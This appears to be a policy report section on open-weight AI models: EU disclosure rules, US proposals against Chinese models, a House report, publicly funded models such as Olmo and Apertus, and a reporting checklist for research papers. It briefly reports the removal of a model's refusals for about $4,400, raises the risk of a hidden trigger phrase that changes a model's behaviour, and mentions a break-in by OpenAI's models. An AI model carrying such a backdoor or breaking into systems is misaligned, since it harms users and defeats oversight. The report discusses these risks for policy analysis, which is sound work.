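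The part of the EU's AI Act most useful to researchers may be the requirement that developers publish a summary of their training data, which also applies to open models. The European Commission's template for the summary asks developers to name the main public datasets and list the websites they drew on most. This is too little information to rebuild a model, but it can show whether a source such as a particular newspaper was in the training text. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

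The exemption makes openness cheaper but doesn't require companies to publish anything. It therefore doesn't create the openness trap, but it also gives researchers no right to the next version.

### American policy on open weights

The United States has no general law on open-weight models. In 2024 a Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, recommended supporting open models while collecting evidence about their risks. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan also encouraged companies to publish open models.

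Kimi K3 turned the debate towards Chinese models in the summer of 2026. According to Constantin (2026), *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, nearly 200 American start-ups urged Trump not to ban these models, warning that a ban would destroy hundreds of young companies and give the market to Anthropic.

By mid-October the government had neither banned the models nor put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes two narrower proposals in Congress, neither of which was law at the time:

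- The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.
- A clause in the Senate's defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It would also cover models "substantially derived" from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging.

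In November the administration was considering a milder rule that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the result of a seven-month investigation. Their foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think a model would be harder to remove because people can copy, alter and rename it.

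Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes what the investigators found at three American companies. Airbnb uses modified Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere built the main model in its programming tool Cursor on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an outside developer identified the Moonshot model. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one of them could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately.

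The chairmen describe a real risk of dependence, though some of their evidence weakens their case. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The committees also accepted that running the models on American computers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. DoorDash's answer suggests that businesses can stop using a model quickly unless they have built it deep into a larger system.

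The security findings are more worrying. Bot Mutiny reports that people spent an estimated $4,400 to cut one Chinese model's refusal rate for harmful requests from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. Publishing any capable model's weights carries this danger, whoever made the model, and barring honest American users would do little to reduce it.

The chairmen also argue that China's low prices may not last. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. American companies and universities both depend on the next version being free.

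Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations. They include:

- an American programme to develop open-weight models
- a standard for recording where a model came from, and a list of the AI components in each product
- a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure
- systematic government testing of Chinese models

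Bot Mutiny reports that the ban would also cover federal systems and allow a few waivers. The chairmen separately asked the administration to give American open-weight developers access to federal computers.

### What limits would mean for laboratories that use Qwen

The committees investigated companies, and businesses have made most of the public argument against restrictions. Laboratories also have a reason to oppose restrictions, because many published experiments already use Qwen.

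A laboratory that runs a downloaded copy on its own computers sends nothing to Alibaba, and Alibaba can't switch the copy off. The two main risks in the Huawei comparison, spying and sudden loss of supply, are therefore small. But a restriction could make earlier work hard to repeat. A team that couldn't use Qwen on a government project couldn't rerun an old Qwen experiment there, even though the files still worked. The FIREWALL Act's exceptions include security research but not ordinary science.

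The number of laboratories the limits would affect depends on details that Congress hasn't settled. American universities receive most of their federal research money as grants, but the House recommendation concerns contracts. If the final rules also covered grants, they would affect far more research. A defence rule on derived models could also be hard to apply to academic work. If a university trained its own small model and used Qwen to write a fifth of the practice questions, the team would need to know whether a fifth was "substantial", and it might never learn which other models had helped to produce the public data it used for the rest.

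Researchers have good reasons to be cautious about Qwen, especially in some fields. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen has no information about the Tiananmen Square killings, so a historian of China should not use it to sort documents without checking the results. In October 2026, Interpretic AI measured censorship in Qwen's answers to political questions in Chinese. Hirundo found that the security of code written by Qwen3-Coder varied depending on which client the instructions named. Both companies publish altered versions of Qwen, which gives them an interest in finding faults. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication of either result by 1 November.

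Outsiders could publish altered versions only because they had the weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues more broadly that openness makes a system easier to examine. It gives the example of Hugging Face, which turned to an open model when closed ones refused to help it analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's models. The open model was Nvidia's compressed version of one from Z.ai, the Chinese developer that the House chairmen consider especially dangerous. Under a rule like the Senate's, Nvidia's version would still count as Chinese.

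However, a model could behave normally in every test and differently when a rare phrase appears, and having the weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the phrase. This risk matters much more for code that a laboratory runs on its network than for labels that it checks against a hand-coded sample.

Requiring researchers to state which models they used would therefore be easier to justify than banning local copies. It would give the government most of the information it wants, and readers of a paper need that information anyway. Laboratories can also prepare for stricter rules by running new projects on two models from different countries.

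### Public and non-profit models

Public money could pay for the next version if companies stopped publishing models. Three projects show how far this has gone.

Ai2, founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, publishes its Olmo models with their training data, code and checkpoints. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 put the cost of training the larger one at roughly $3 million in rented computing, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

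Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. It comes in two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its developers trained both on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than a thousand languages, leaving out websites whose owners had objected to AI training. They also published the training code and what is needed to rebuild the dataset. By the formula used for the AI Act, training the larger version took about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, a little under the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

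The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia announced the third project in August 2025. Ai2 leads it, working with several universities to build fully open models for scientists over five years. The NSF promised $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, mostly in equipment and software.

| | Olmo 3 | Apertus | NSF–Nvidia project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mainly philanthropy | Swiss public institutions | The NSF and Nvidia, about half each |
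| Largest model | 32 billion parameters | 70 billion | Not fixed in advance |
| Who makes the chips | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Training data and code | Published | Code published, with tools to rebuild the data | Publication promised |

The public projects' budgets are tiny by industry standards. The American project has about $30 million a year, while Alibaba plans to spend nearly $18 billion a year on cloud and AI infrastructure, almost 600 times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Alibaba's money also pays for computers that serve its customers. But no public project could match Kimi K3.1 Pro on $30 million a year.

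Many researchers could switch to Olmo or Apertus without changing model size, because both come in the 7 to 8 billion parameter range that dominates published work. Use is still low, though. Each public or non-profit developer appears in fewer of the papers Dong and colleagues examined than DeepSeek, the fifth most common open-weight developer. Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, is among the most used models with 1 billion parameters, mainly because scientists who study training need its data and checkpoints.

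One reason for the low use is that reviewers expect comparisons with well-known models, so researchers choose Llama or Qwen even where Olmo would do. Strong company models also tend to score better for their size. Funding good fine-tuned versions and documentation could increase use at lower cost than funding a much larger model.

A government can cancel the successor to a public project when its budget changes, just as a company can when its strategy changes. But if the developer has published the data and code, another group with enough computing power can continue the work, which nobody outside Meta could do with Llama.

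All three projects run on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia also provides half of the funding for the American one. That fits the company's interest in getting more people to train models, and the results can still be open, but it leaves the projects exposed to one supplier's prices and priorities. Ai2 has shown that this dependence can be avoided. It trained its first 7-billion-parameter model twice, once on Nvidia's chips and once on AMD's in LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland, and the two versions performed about equally well.

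### What papers should report about their models

Researchers can also limit the damage when a supplier withdraws a model. Dong and colleagues propose a checklist for researchers to complete for every model they use. It has general items for all models, plus one set for hosted models and another for models that run locally.

| Applies to | What to report |
|---|---|
| Every model | Exact name and version |
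| | What the model did in the study, such as labelling data or judging answers |
| | Date of use |
| | Full prompts, or the code that produced them |
| | Settings such as temperature and maximum length |
| | Number of runs and how much the results varied |
| Hosted models | The platform, and whether the model had memory, web search or other tools |
| | Whether the company has announced a shutdown date |
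| | A plan for repeating the work after shutdown |
| | Number of requests, tokens and approximate cost |
| Local models | Type and number of chips, and computing time |
| | Exact file version, any compression, and the software version |

Most of the general items already appear in at least one of four existing standards, which come from the NeurIPS and AAAI conferences, the ACL community and a group of behavioural scientists. None of the four covers a model's shutdown date or a plan for what researchers will do after it. That plan can be to publish the model's raw answers, repeat the main test on a named open-weight model, or state that nobody will be able to repeat the work exactly.

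Repeating the test on an open-weight model is the most valuable of these options. Suppose a team labels 10,000 speeches with a closed model and finds that opposition parties sound angrier than the government. If the team finds a similar difference with a local copy of Olmo, later researchers can use Olmo to check the finding on new speeches after the closed model is withdrawn. They couldn't do that with only the closed model's saved answers.

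The platform matters because some resellers advertise a leading model and serve a different one, according to research cited by Dong and colleagues. Dong and colleagues' own audit couldn't tell which papers had used a reseller. The checklist records the seller's name, which lets readers judge the risk but can't prove which model produced the results.

A longer form also takes more time to fill in, and some groups might be put at a disadvantage by answering honestly. A reviewer who sees that a team spent $40 on a small model may ask for tests on an expensive one. Dong and colleagues want reviewers to treat the items as reporting requirements, not reasons to reject a paper, and to justify any request for more computing. They also want conferences to revise the list regularly, as medical journals do with their reporting guidelines.

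A checklist works only if conferences enforce it, and the software engineering badges show that a check at publication doesn't keep code running. But the items most easily lost, such as the exact version, the date and the raw answers, take a few minutes to save during the experiment, and a team that didn't save the answers can't recover them after a shutdown.
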